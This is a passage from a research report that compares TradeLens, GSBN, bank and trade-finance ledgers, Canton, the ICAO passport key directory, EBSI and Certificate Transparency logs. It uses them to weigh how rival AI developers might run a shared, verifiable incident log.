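Percentages like this probably overstate how much members used the platform. Maersk was already claiming in July 2019 that TradeLens covered more than half of the world's container cargo, according to Maritime Professional's *Hapag-Lloyd, ONE Join TradeLens Platform* (2019). That figure included Hapag-Lloyd and ONE, which had only just joined and did not finish connecting their systems until two years later, as IBM's *Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express Complete TradeLens Integration* (2021) reported. During this process, a TradeLens executive told Jovanovic and colleagues that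 only Maersk's data was so far available to all parties.

### The closure

Maersk and IBM announced on 29 November 2022 that they would close TradeLens, and they planned to take it offline by the end of March 2023. Rotem Hershko, Maersk's head of business platforms, said they had built a viable platform but had not achieved "full global industry collaboration", and that TradeLens could not meet the financial expectations of an independent business.

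Two people at other companies told GTR they were shocked, because Maersk's involvement had made the project look stable. Members had about four months to make other arrangements. The platform's policy was to store hashes indefinitely, but the platform itself lasted only a little over four years after going live. A carrier with its own node could in principle keep its copy of the hashes, but it would also need the hashed documents, some of which were on machines it did not own.

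### Did Maersk's ownership kill it?

The Maritime Executive's *Maersk and IBM Abandon Blockchain TradeLens Platform* (2022) reports analysts' view that the industry was sceptical of a product part-owned by a competitor. An undated case study, *TradeLens*, concludes that shipping companies continued to see the platform as a Maersk product, despite the separate subsidiary, and did not want to give a competitor confidential data. Najati, in *Exploring the failure factors of blockchain adopting projects* (2025), lists confidentiality concerns among the main obstacles, along with unclear governance and too little involvement of the platform's intended users.

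Ti Insight objects that most of the large carriers did join, but notes that outsiders do not know what terms they agreed to. A carrier could also have joined in name only and supplied very little. That seems less likely of Hapag-Lloyd and ONE, which agreed to run nodes and spent two years connecting their systems.

Distrust of Maersk better explains why freight forwarders, the companies that arrange transport for the owners of goods, were absent. Maersk had its own logistics business, and several forwarders told Garrido that they doubted its motives and wondered whether it wanted to cut them out of the chain. Hiding their data from Maersk would not have resolved their concerns, because they feared losing their role as well as their secrets.

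The other explanations concern money. Javier Gallardo, director of Portic, which runs the port of Barcelona's data-sharing system, told PierNext that customers wanted to trace their cargo but would not pay what TradeLens charged. Terminals and forwarders supplied data and got little in return. He blamed the high price partly on the cost of the technology and thought a more traditional system might have done the same job for less. Garrido said Maersk also failed to convince cargo owners that the service was worth the extra expense. Ti Insight suspects that those who did sign up paid too little to keep it going.

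The savings also depended on customs authorities accepting electronic documents. Several still required paper originals with stamps and signatures, so companies using TradeLens could not give up paper. Gallardo thought TradeLens should have concentrated on electronic bills of lading, which are more valuable, but these competed with systems the carriers were developing themselves.

Digital trade platforms with different owners were failing at about the same time as TradeLens. GTR reports that we.trade, another blockchain platform backed by IBM, shut down in June 2022 after it could not find more investment. HSBC closed Serai, a trading platform it owned outright, because the platform did not make money. Lars Jensen, a container-shipping consultant quoted in iStart's *Maersk, IBM abandon blockchain platform*, said TradeLens was "born out of the blockchain hype" of five years earlier. These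 failures make it plausible that TradeLens closed for lack of paying customers, even without distrust, but they do not rule out distrust as a cause.

All of these witnesses have a stake in the matter. Hershko spoke for an owner, and Garrido and Gallardo work for organisations that provide their own logistics data systems. Maersk's ownership seems to have delayed its large rivals from joining by about a year and helped to keep the forwarders away. It explains the closure less well, since the carriers were members by 2022 and the platform still did not earn enough.

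### The TradeLens Agreement and its antitrust exemption

Competitors who build a platform together have to discuss their operations, which can violate antitrust law if it reduces competition. Five TradeLens carriers addressed this risk in the United States by filing an agreement with the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping. The commission's *Notice of Agreements Filed* (2019) lists the parties to the TradeLens Agreement, No. 201328, as CMA CGM, Hapag-Lloyd, Maersk, MSC and ONE.

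According to the law firm Proskauer (2020), the agreement allowed the carriers to discuss what data they would supply to the platform, who could use it and for what, and how to store and protect it. They could also suggest new products and discuss the terms for putting bills of lading on the ledger. They could not use the agreement to discuss how many ships to run or what to charge their customers. The agreement took effect on 6 February 2020, when the deadline for the Commission to reject it passed.

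This was possible because American law has given shipping special treatment since 1916. Ocean carriers must file certain agreements with the Commission, including agreements on rates, the sharing of traffic and "cooperative working arrangements". Once an agreement takes effect, the carriers have a limited exemption from federal antitrust law for what they do under it. According to the Commission, Congress wanted to let carriers collaborate so that they would not merge into a few large companies. The Commission monitors the agreements and can ask a federal court to stop one that is likely to unreasonably raise costs or reduce service. The exemption is for shipping, so A, B and C could not use it.

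The Federal Maritime Commission has since taken a narrower view of what qualifies. Its *Order on Investigation* (2026), issued on 6 March, concerns an agreement among 21 carriers in the World Shipping Council, a trade association whose members run about 90 percent of the world's scheduled cargo services. The Council had filed the agreement as a cooperative working arrangement. The Commission relied on a 1973 Supreme Court decision that this phrase covers only activities similar to the others on the statutory list, which concern the day-to-day running of a shipping business. It examined each of the agreement's seven subjects separately.

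| Subject | Commission's decision |
|---|---|
| Competition law and related regulation | Cancelled |
| Positions on treaties and on tax and trade laws | Cancelled |
| Trade association activities | Cancelled |
| Positions on rules for ports and other infrastructure | Serious doubts, but the Council could try to justify it |
| Positions on rules for information technology, customs and electronic bills of lading | Serious doubts, but the Council could try to justify it |
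| Environmental matters, such as ships' emissions | Probably qualifies, if the Council justifies it |
| Safety and security, such as dangerous cargo and ship fires | Probably qualifies, if the Council justifies it |

The Council had 60 days to submit a narrower agreement, and the Commission set 26 September 2026 as the deadline for a final decision. In *FMC Draws a Line on Carrier Coordination*, Nolan, Morrissey and colleagues (2026) interpret the order as part of a rise in enforcement that they expect to continue.

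The order does not mention the TradeLens Agreement. Supplying shipment data is closer to running a shipping business than lobbying is, but carriers that wanted to build a similar platform now would have less reason to assume that all their discussions were exempt. The Council's agreement had been in force for more than four years before the Commission opened its investigation. Carriers that relied on the cancelled parts keep their protection for that earlier period.

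The Council had also asked to add databases of incidents involving cargo that breaks the rules. Such databases would resemble an incident log for AI developers more closely than anything on TradeLens does. The Commission did not rule on the request because it was still under preliminary review in March, but it treated safety as one of the two subjects most likely to qualify.

### GSBN

GSBN incorporated in Hong Kong in 2021 as a non-profit. Ledger Insights' *Shipping blockchain network GSBN adds Portbase, ICTSI and Westport as members* lists eight founding investors. Three were shipping lines (COSCO Shipping Lines, OOCL and Hapag-Lloyd) and five were port companies (COSCO Shipping Ports, Hutchison Ports, PSA International, Qingdao Port and Shanghai International Port Group). CMA CGM, Evergreen, Yang Ming and the port operator DP World were in the group that announced the project in 2018 but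 were not among the founding investors.

LF Decentralized Trust's *GSBN simplifies global trade with Hyperledger Fabric* says GSBN's founders made it a non-profit because they expected competitors to distrust a platform launched by large companies. Membership fees partly fund GSBN. Its managers lead decisions on strategy, products and technology, while the founders sit on the board, lend experts and encourage others to join.

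This is more neutral than ownership by Maersk and IBM, but COSCO has a lot of influence. It owns OOCL, so three of the eight founders, including two of the three shipping lines, belong to the same group. Garrido told PierNext that the Chinese government promoted GSBN to keep its ports out of a Western system, although he said he was not very familiar with how GSBN works.

GSBN placed nodes in China, the United States and Singapore because members worried about where their data would be stored and which country would control it. Each founder has its own Fabric installation, but many members use shared ones that GSBN runs. According to RTTNews, members encrypt their data before sending it, and GSBN cannot read it without their authorisation. This is close to what A, B and C would want from O.

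GSBN began with a smaller task than TradeLens. Its first product, Cargo Release, replaced the paperwork for collecting a container from a port and cut the time required from days to hours. It launched in China and Southeast Asia in August 2021 and reached Rotterdam in March 2022. By September 2022, more than 10,000 customers had used it for over a million shipments. The port operator ICTSI set it up in two weeks, but adopting one application at a port takes much less work than connecting all of a carrier's systems to TradeLens.

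GSBN was still in operation in late 2026. In May, IQAX (2026), which makes an electronic bill of lading that runs on GSBN, announced the first live Hapag-Lloyd shipment, from Mundra to Chicago, under a new link with an Indian document platform. According to the announcement, companies in GSBN's network handle more than half of the world's containers. As with TradeLens, this figure describes the companies' total business, not how many shipments they record on the ledger. In September, GSBN appointed the shipping association BIMCO to its board. According to BIMCO (2026), over 45 million paper bills of lading still change hands each year.

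### Neutral ownership and the other differences

GSBN has outlived TradeLens, but the two differ in more than ownership. GSBN started with one product that immediately saved its users time, whereas TradeLens tried to connect the whole industry. Maersk and IBM expected TradeLens to support itself as an independent business, while GSBN does not aim to make a profit. Chinese ports and a large Chinese carrier also backed GSBN from the start. TradeLens might have made the same losses under a neutral owner, and Maersk might have kept a smaller and cheaper product going.

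The two histories show that rivals will sometimes join a ledger that a competitor owns, if they can run their own nodes, keep their data separate and get legal protection for their discussions. They also show that non-profit status does not guarantee that rivals will join or stay. Hapag-Lloyd used both platforms, and CMA CGM moved from the early GSBN group to TradeLens.

For AI developers, Gallardo's complaint about suppliers who get little in return may matter as much as who owns the ledger. A port that uses Cargo Release gets a benefit each time it hands over a container. When B files an incident report, most of the immediate benefit goes to A and C, and B gets something back only if A and C report their own incidents.

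## Bank and passport records: what makes a trusted operator acceptable there

Rival banks have shared a central operator, SWIFT, since the 1970s. They own it jointly, and it carries messages between them about payments and other business. Border authorities check foreign passports using a directory that a United Nations agency runs. Both groups find a central operator easier to accept than A, B and C would, mainly because of the kind of record involved, not the software.

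### One balance, two payments

Suppose a company has 100 in its account and sends two payments of 80 at almost the same moment, one to a supplier and one to its landlord. The bank makes a payment only if the account holds enough money, so who gets paid depends on the order in which the bank processes them.

| Order | Balance after the first payment | Second payment | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|
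| Supplier, then landlord | 100 − 80 = 20 | Refused, because 20 is less than 80 | Supplier |
| Landlord, then supplier | 100 − 80 = 20 | Refused, because 20 is less than 80 | Landlord |

The bank can process the payments in either order, but all its machines must use the same one. If two machines each received a different payment first, both would find 100 in the account and pay, so the bank would pay out 160 from a balance of 100.

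An incident log rarely contains this kind of conflict. If B reports that its agent deleted a customer's files and C reports a data leak, both reports can be valid, whichever is recorded first. The order may matter if two developers want credit for disclosing the same flaw, or if A corrects a declaration twice. But no report uses up something that another report needs, so the orderer's main service to a bank is much less useful to AI developers.

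### Who notices a false entry

An agreed order does not stop a bank from recording the wrong amount. People usually notice such errors because somebody loses money. If the bank credits the supplier with 8 instead of 80, the supplier will compare its statement with its invoice and complain, as will the company if the bank takes 800 from its account. Each party knows what the entry should be and has a reason to dispute a wrong one.

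Banks and their customers also routinely check for errors. In a reconciliation, two parties compare their records of the same payments line by line and investigate any entry that differs or that only one of them has. Supervisors can demand a bank's books and penalise it for false ones, so two parties that agree on a false entry still risk discovery.

These checks work less well when the person who loses money cannot see the entry. For example, a company might borrow from several banks against the same invoice. Each bank's record of its loan matches the company's, so reconciliation finds nothing wrong. Wragg's *Trade’s blockchain proponents face reality check as hype fades* describes a registry that the company MonetaGo built to catch this fraud. A lender publishes a fingerprint of the invoice, and other lenders can check, without learning who the client is, whether anyone has already financed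 it.

The registry works because the same invoice produces the same fingerprint twice, whereas an unreported incident produces none.

MonetaGo ran the registry on a blockchain for four years, then announced in June 2022 that it was moving to ordinary cloud computing, which was cheaper and faster at global volumes. Its chief executive, Jesse Chenard, told Wragg that blockchain still suits low-volume settings where participants distrust each other and are willing and able to run the nodes. A, B and C would fit that description fairly well.

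### we.trade and Contour

Banks have also built shared ledgers for financing trade. Two of the best known, we.trade and Contour, closed because their owners stopped paying for them.

The banks behind we.trade set it up as an independent company in 2017. Its eleven bank shareholders included Deutsche Bank, HSBC, Santander and UBS. In 2019 it began selling access to a platform based on Hyperledger Fabric, and 16 banks in 15 countries joined. The platform handled open-account trade, in which the seller delivers the goods before the buyer pays. The buyer's bank could irrevocably promise to pay the invoice on its due date, and the platform made the payment automatically once the parties had met the agreed terms.

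Mark Cudden, then we.trade's chief technology officer, said the company had "found a way to turn competitors into collaborators". But in 2020 many shareholders declined to invest again, and the company cut about half its staff. IBM took a 7 per cent stake that May, according to Finextra, and a further round in 2021 raised €5.5 million. In a statement on 30 May 2022, quoted in Wass (2022), the company said transactions were growing every month but not quickly enough. The shareholders could not agree on new funding, and we.trade closed.

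David Sutter of Marco Polo Network, a similar platform, told Wass that its payment product had been designed "to solve bank problems" and that few corporate customers wanted it. He told Wragg that a bank-owned consortium is purely a cost to its owners, who sometimes look only one budget cycle ahead. An incident log would also be a cost to its members and would have no paying customers.

Contour handled letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a seller who presents the right documents. One such deal can involve more than 20 organisations. According to Wragg, Contour cut the processing time from 5–10 days to less than one day. HSBC led the group of banks that founded Contour in 2020, and Contour used Corda, R3's ledger software.

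DigFin's *Digitizing trade finance in the post-Contour world* (2024) reports that customers liked Contour's platform. However, banks still carried out the underlying transactions over SWIFT, so Contour added to the old system instead of replacing it. One founding bank took more than two years to start using it. In 2023 the shareholders refused to provide more money. The bank staff on Contour's board came from the teams that used the platform and wanted it to continue, but the banks' investment departments refused to fund it. The chief executive, Carl Wegner, says he pitched the company to 170 venture capital firms and family offices, and none invested.

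Contour told its members in late October 2023 that it would shut down permanently at the end of November. According to Documentary Credit World's *Contour Latest TF Platform to Cease Operations* (2023), users had until then to complete or move outstanding transactions and download any data they needed, after which they would lose access. This gave them about five weeks, compared with about four months at TradeLens. Xalts, a financial technology company based in Hong Kong, bought Contour to keep it running, but the sale closed in January 2024, after the download deadline.

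The deadline suggests that many users read their records through Contour's platform and had no usable copies of their own. This is a serious weakness for an incident log, because a court or investigator may want a report years after the event. Members' own copies would fix this, but if A, B and C recorded only fingerprints, each would have to be required to keep the documents.

That duty would have to be in a contract. Komgo, a platform for financing commodity trades, replaced its blockchain with simpler technology. Its head of communications, Doug Court, told Wragg that trust on a private chain comes from the terms members sign when they join. In a dispute, they turn to those terms, not the technical design.

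### Canton: an orderer that cannot read the messages

The Canton Network, a ledger system for financial institutions, encrypts transactions so that the operator of its ordering service, called the sequencer, cannot read them. The sequencer and a mediator, which collects the parties' approvals, together form a synchronizer.

Canton Network's *Global Synchronizer Architecture* sets out what happens when a member submits a transaction:

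1. The member's software encrypts the parts that each party needs to see, known as views, and sends them to the sequencer with a list of recipients.
2. The sequencer places the message in order and delivers it to those recipients.
3. Each recipient decrypts its view, checks it and sends an approval or a rejection to the mediator.
4. The mediator works out the result and sends it back through the sequencer, and each recipient updates its own ledger.

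The whole process typically takes less than a second. According to Daml's *System Architecture FAQ*, part of the documentation for Canton's software, the sender creates a single-use key for each view and encrypts the view with it. The sender then encrypts the seed, a value from which the key can be recomputed, with the recipient's public key. Only the recipient has the private key needed to recover the seed and open the view.

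The sequencer can still prevent a double payment. Daml's *Overview and Assumptions* states that whenever two participants see the same two requests, they see them in the same order. In the earlier example, the company's bank would receive both requests for 80, approve the first and reject the second. The sequencer would not need to know that either request concerned a payment.

The operator sees who must receive each message and assigns the message a time and a place in the sequence. The mediator also learns which parties have approved. In a small group, this information could be enough to start a rumour, as with Fabric's private data collections.

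A group of organisations called super-validators runs Canton's main synchronizer, and each operates both a sequencer and a mediator. The Global Synchronizer Foundation governs the synchronizer. Goldman Sachs, Moody's Ratings and Hong Kong FMI Services joined the foundation in March 2025, according to the Linux Foundation's *World’s Largest Financial Institutions Join the Canton Network’s Global Synchronizer Foundation* (2025). No single super-validator can censor a transaction or forge an approval, and the system works correctly as long as fewer than a third of them are faulty or malicious.

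A private group can instead use a synchronizer that one organisation operates, as Canton Network's *Synchronizer* explains. O could fill this role for A, B and C. The encryption would stop O from reading B's report and leaking it, an improvement on Fabric's default, but O could still delay the report or fail to deliver it.

The synchronizer does not check what a transaction contains, so the parties have to check it themselves. In a payment, they have money at stake and know what they agreed to. With an incident report, A and C could confirm that B had filled in every field, but not that the report was true.

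Privacy also makes it harder to know whether the record is complete. *Deep Dive on Permissioned Blockchains*, a forum post, warns that outsiders and even many members may have limited ability to verify activity in Canton's private domains. If B shared a report only with A through a Fabric private data collection, C's peer would still hold a hash of it. Canton sends participants only the parts of a transaction that concern them, so C might never learn that the report existed.

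### How border officers check a passport chip

More than 140 states and other bodies issue electronic passports, and over a billion are in circulation, according to *ePassport Basics* from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the technical standards for passports. The chip in each passport stores the holder's details and a digital signature from the issuing state.

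To check the signature, a border officer's equipment uses two certificates, which are signed files that link a public key to its owner. Each state has a country certificate, which it uses to vouch for a larger number of document signer certificates. These in turn vouch for the signatures on individual passports. The check has three steps:

1. The equipment reads the signed data from the chip and checks the signature against the document signer certificate.
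2. It checks the document signer certificate against the country certificate.
3. It checks that neither certificate is on the state's current revocation list, which names certificates that are no longer safe to trust.

A forger who alters the photograph on the chip fails the first step, and one who also signs the altered data with a home-made certificate fails the second. States commonly use each document signer certificate for no more than three months or 100,000 documents, whichever comes first, to limit the damage if someone steals a signing key.

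Each state therefore needs certificates from all the others. If 140 issuers exchanged them in pairs, they would need 140 × 139 / 2 = 9,730 exchanges. ICAO's Public Key Directory lets each participating state upload its own certificates and revocation lists to one place and download the other states'.

The Public Key Directory is a central directory (ICAO calls it "centralized"), not a blockchain. ICAO's secretariat administers it with a private company, and participants pay fees to cover the cost. ICAO (2026) announced that a new version would launch on 27 March 2026.

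### Why states accept a central directory

States that distrust each other can accept this arrangement because the operator, ICAO, has little power to deceive them. ICAO does not have their private keys, so it cannot sign a passport or a certificate in their name.

A state must also give ICAO its country certificate by a secure route before it can upload anything. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a diplomatic pouch and a personal exchange between diplomats as acceptable methods. E-mail is acceptable too if the recipient verifies the certificate separately, for example against a printed hash that arrives by diplomatic mail. ICAO then uses the certificate to check everything the state uploads.

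Besides using ICAO's copy, border authorities can exchange country certificates directly with other states or use Master Lists, which are collections of country certificates that participants compile and sign. ICAO advises that the more copies a state obtains from different sources, the more confident it can be that a certificate is genuine. Members of a ledger gain the same kind of protection when they compare their copies of the chain.

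The directory also holds nothing secret. Anyone can download its contents for free, and it does not store travellers' personal information, according to Airways' *ICAO Launches New Border Verification System* (2026). A leak from an incident log, by contrast, could make B lose customers or help attackers exploit a flaw in its systems.

ICAO could still do harm by withholding a revocation list, because border officers might then accept passports signed with a stolen key. This is easier to notice because states must issue a new list every 90 days even if they have revoked nothing, which makes an overdue list a warning sign.

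AI developers could adopt a similar rule for incidents. Each would sign a statement every 90 days, even when it had nothing to report. A and C would notice if B's statement was missing. If B signed a statement that it had no incidents and one later came to light, they would have proof of a false claim, but they would have to learn of the incident some other way.

### Truth by issuance

A valid signature on a passport chip shows that the state issued the data and that nobody has altered it since. For a passport this is nearly all that matters, because the state has the authority to issue it and its decision makes the record correct. If a state deliberately issues a passport in a false name, the chip will still pass every check.

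The officer also has the traveller at the desk, so border equipment can compare their face with the photograph on the chip. This catches people who use a genuine passport belonging to someone who looks similar. The signature check shows that the photograph is the one the state put there, and the comparison tests the record against something outside it, the traveller's face.

### The European Blockchain Services Infrastructure

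The European Blockchain Services Infrastructure (EBSI) applies the same principle to diplomas, business credentials and other documents, but it is a permissioned ledger. EBSI began in 2018 as a project of 29 European countries and the European Commission.

The ledger holds document hashes and lists of authorised issuers, not the documents themselves. According to EBSI's *Timestamp*, a basic entry contains a document's hash, the account that submitted it, the block number and the time. Other registries show who may issue which kind of document. For example, a Greek university can sign a graduate's diploma, and a Spanish university can check the signature and look up whether the issuer is accredited to award diplomas. No personal data goes on the chain, according to EBSI's *Blockchain explained*.

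Europeum-EDIC, a public body governed by ten EU member states, was created in May 2024 and then took over EBSI from the original partnership. EBSI's *Operated by Europeum-EDIC* describes Europeum-EDIC as the sole operator, independent of the Commission and answerable to an assembly of its members. Independent organisations host the nodes, but Europeum-EDIC must approve each one. Any organisation in the EU, Norway or Liechtenstein may apply to host one. Some nodes, called validators, propose and sign new blocks, while the others only keep copies of the ledger.

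EBSI moved to a production network with 20 nodes in 2026. An October article (EBSI, 2026) covers its business launch, which aims to let organisations build their own services on the network. EBSI has technical guides for timestamping documents and registering issuers, but its *Docs* still lists product tracing and the transfer of digital assets as "coming soon". So it is too early to judge how well EBSI works in regular use.

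EBSI and the passport directory both help people check whether a signature comes from an authorised issuer, but the passport directory does so without a ledger. Under the checklist in EBSI's own guide, some projects should use a central database, or even e-mails and spreadsheets. One question on the checklist is whether the parties might dispute who controls the data. A, B and C would answer yes, which favours a ledger. States could give the same answer about passport certificates, but they accept ICAO as a central operator because it can neither forge certificates nor learn secrets from them.

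### A developer reporting on itself

Unlike a state issuing a passport, B has no authority to make the contents of an incident report correct by signing it. If B's agent deleted 4,000 of a customer's files and B reports 40, the signed report is still wrong.

Opposing interests give less protection to AI records than to bank records. The supplier in the payment example has both a reason to object and a bank statement that shows the error. A and C might be glad to expose a false report from B, but they cannot see B's servers. The people who know what happened are mostly B's own employees, who may have reasons to keep quiet.

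Some incidents do have a counterparty. The customer whose files disappeared knows roughly what is missing and may want compensation. If the ledger let the customer add a signed statement next to B's report, confirming or disputing it, that entry would have some of the support a bank record has. The customer could also report an incident that B left out.

A training run has no outside victim, and a near miss or a failure during internal testing may not have one either. A cloud company's bill could give a rough check on A's compute figure, but not if A owns its data centres. In these cases the members would need an auditor with access to the developer's systems, much as bank examiners have access to a bank's books. Unless a law grants this access, A, B and C would have to agree to it in the contract they sign when they join.

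## Certificate Transparency: a shared log whose operators are checked

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. A single organisation runs each log, so the log does not need a group of ordering nodes to reach agreement, as Fabric does. Outsiders check the operator's work with short mathematical proofs. Several operators compete with each other, and some also issue the certificates that the logs record. For A, B and C, a log of this kind is the main technical alternative to a ledger.

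### False website certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it must check that the public key it receives belongs to the bank. A certificate authority vouches for this by signing a certificate for the site. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any site. A criminal who obtains a false certificate for the bank and can intercept its traffic can pose as the bank.

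In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. According to Transparency.dev, a site about the logs, they issued over 500 fake certificates and used them to intercept traffic from Iran. The certificates had valid signatures, and the owners of the real sites had no list where they could have seen them.

Google launched the first log in March 2013. DigiCert, a certificate authority, followed in September, and two other certificate authorities, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt, have also run logs. Site owners can watch the logs for certificates in their name. In 2015, Google's monitoring software found a certificate for google.com that Google had not authorised. Symantec had issued it and, according to SSLMate, a company that monitors the logs, had made over 100 such test certificates for 76 domains. After further misconduct, all the major platforms stopped trusting Symantec.

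SSLMate's founder, Ayer (2025), in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, describes the process:

1. The authority sends the details of a planned certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt.
3. The authority puts the receipts into the finished certificate.
4. The browser counts the receipts from logs it recognises. If there are too few, it shows an error page and refuses to load the site.

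### A Merkle tree with four entries

The logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. The operator's software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, called the root, is left. This tree holds four certificates, with invented four-character hashes.

| Name | How to compute it | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | hash(certificate 1) | 3b9a |
| h2 | hash(certificate 2) | c04e |
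| h3 | hash(certificate 3) | 81d7 |
| h4 | hash(certificate 4) | f265 |
| h12 | hash(h1, h2) | 5ac8 |
| h34 | hash(h3, h4) | 0e73 |
| root | hash(h12, h34) | b61f |

If the operator altered certificate 1, h1, h12 and the root would all change. The last fingerprint of a simple chain gives the same protection, but to check that an early entry belongs to a chain of a million entries, someone would have to recompute every later link. A tree allows much shorter proofs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, defines two kinds of proof for these logs.

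An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. Suppose the bank has certificate 3 and knows that the root is b61f. The log sends it two hashes, h4 and h12, and the bank's software does the rest:

1. It hashes certificate 3 and gets h3, which is 81d7.
2. It hashes h3 with h4 and gets h34, which is 0e73.
3. It hashes h12 with h34 and gets b61f, which matches the root.

If certificate 3 were not in the tree, the operator would have to find other hashes that led to b61f, and there is no practical way to do that. The bank does not need to see the other three certificates.

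Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log with a million entries has about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For 1.25 billion entries, the size one DigiCert log had reached by April 2025, the proof has at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the bank saved the root when the log held three certificates. At that time h3 had no partner, so the root was hash(h12, h3), say d92c. The log now has four certificates and the root b61f. It sends the bank h12, h3 and h4, and the bank's software makes three calculations:

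1. It hashes h12 with h3 and gets d92c, the old root.
2. It hashes h3 with h4 and gets 0e73.
3. It hashes h12 with 0e73 and gets b61f, the new root.

The same h12 and h3 produce both roots, so the first three certificates have not changed. If the operator had replaced certificate 1, the new tree would have a different h12, and no single value of h12 would produce both roots.

### Signed tree heads and the promise to publish

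Both proofs require a root that the operator cannot later disown, so each log regularly publishes a signed tree head, which contains the number of entries, the root and the log's signature.

In the original design, the log immediately signs a receipt, which is only a promise to add the entry to the tree within a set time, conventionally 24 hours (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). If the log misses the deadline, whoever holds the receipt can prove it, because the log signed the promise but cannot produce an inclusion proof. B would be in a stronger position with such a receipt than it is in Fabric, where it struggles to show that the orderer ever had its report.

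### Split views, monitors and witnesses

A dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing one with a fake certificate for the bank to the people it wants to deceive and one without it to the bank. Each tree would pass every inclusion and consistency check. But if someone compares the tree heads and finds two with the same number of entries but different roots, the log's signatures on both prove the deception.

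Monitors are organisations that download every entry, recompute the root and compare it with the signed tree head. They also alert site owners to new certificates for their domains. One monitor, SSLMate, has a 51-terabyte database of all the logs. Google's Chrome team runs its own monitor, and *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) reports that the team's engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

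A monitor can submit test certificates and check whether the log publishes them, but a malicious operator could publish those and hide others. Hardenize, a security company, points out that several operators could collude to hide a certificate that has all the required receipts. Chrome once guarded against this by requiring at least one receipt from a log that Google ran. It dropped the rule in 2022 and now relies on auditing, which checks that the logs contain the entries matching receipts that browsers receive in normal use.

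Another defence is to use witnesses, outside parties that each remember the last tree head they saw from a log. When the log has a new tree head, it sends the witness a consistency proof, and the witness checks the proof and signs the tree head. Under the specification *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, users can require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof. If the quorum is a majority, any two quorums overlap, as with Fabric's ordering nodes, so a split view is possible only if at least one witness signs two conflicting histories.

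Witnessing takes few resources, because a witness needs to store only one tree head for each log. A, B and C could all witness a log that O runs, and small log servers such as *siglog 0.1.0* already include software for this. Chrome relies on receipts from more than one operator instead of requiring witness signatures on certificates.

### A flipped bit in 2021

On 30 June 2021, SSLMate's monitor raised an alert because the root hash it had computed from the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a DigiCert log, did not match the log's signed tree head. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) traces the error to entry 65,562,066. A single bit of that entry's hash had flipped before the log signed the tree head, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

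DigiCert could not repair the log because it could not find a certificate that matched the wrong hash, and signing a corrected tree head for the same number of entries would have created the same evidence that exposes a split view. DigiCert made the log read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it. No website was affected.

### DigiCert's failures in 2025

DigiCert lost three more logs in spring 2025 because it had not given them enough computing resources. *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025), the company's own account, dates the first slowdown to 3 March. Google warned DigiCert on 17 March that its logs were missing their deadlines. On 27 March, the Chrome team asked DigiCert to stop accepting certificates at two of them, Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1. The third, Nessie2025, had lost entries.

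New entries were arriving at 2 to 2.5 times the earlier rate. Nessie2025's disks could handle 10,000 operations a second, and the load required at least 20,000. Automatic alerts went off, but nobody acted on the ones for Nessie2025 until 31 March. DigiCert blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership.

Chrome retired Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 on 14 April because its audits were still finding certificates that had valid receipts but were missing from the logs (DeBlasio, 2025, *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*). It retired Nessie2025 a day later. Existing certificates kept working, because a receipt issued before a log's retirement still counts if the certificate also has one from a working log. Chrome requires receipts from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one, and the logs must belong to at least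 two operators.

A fourth DigiCert log, Yeti2025, had similar problems at the end of April. In the public discussion *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues* (Blevins, 2025), an engineer from Let's Encrypt offered DigiCert the caching software that had cut Let's Encrypt's database connections by 90 per cent. DigiCert added 12 machines and reopened the log, but it failed permanently in July. Rival operators could help because they could all see the problem and it revealed nothing they would want to hide from each other.

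### Accident or misconduct

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases, a log issued a receipt for an entry it never added. In four, a log signed tree heads that contradicted each other. One of these four happened because an operator had reused a log's key for a test log.

None of the known causes was an operator trying to cheat, but Ayer lists four as unknown. The record therefore shows that the checks catch accidents. It gives less reason to think they would catch an operator that plans its deception, although a lost entry and a suppressed one leave the same evidence.

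In May 2020, attackers may have stolen the signing key of another DigiCert log. O'Brien (2020) then wrote, in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, that Chrome treats nearly every log incident as equivalent to intentional misbehaviour. The same rule would suit A, B and C. If O failed to publish B's report on time, they could replace O without having to prove why it failed.

A replacement would still have to take over the old records. When DigiCert closed its first log in January 2022, monitors could not read 1,780 of its entries for seven days, according to *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome*. Certificate logs can close once all their certificates have expired, which normally takes a year or two. Incident reports do not expire, so their log would need an archive that outlasts the operator.

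### Log design and browser rules in 2026

Many of the failures happened because logs accepted certificates faster than they could add them to the tree. A newer design, the Static CT API, avoids this by having the log return a receipt only after it has given the entry a place. Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* gives these logs at most one minute to include an entry.

The newer logs are also cheaper. They store the tree in fixed files of 256 entries or hashes that an ordinary web server can send out, so they do not need a large database. Let's Encrypt's annual cloud costs for its old logs were approaching seven figures, and it set 28 February 2026 as the date for shutting them down. Chrome at first accepted a receipt from a new log only alongside one from an old log. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping this condition, and it no longer appears in Chrome's policy.

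From 15 June 2026, Chrome also requires authorities to submit every public website certificate to at least one log, according to DigiCert. Previously, they could leave a certificate out of the logs if the customer did not need it to work in browsers.

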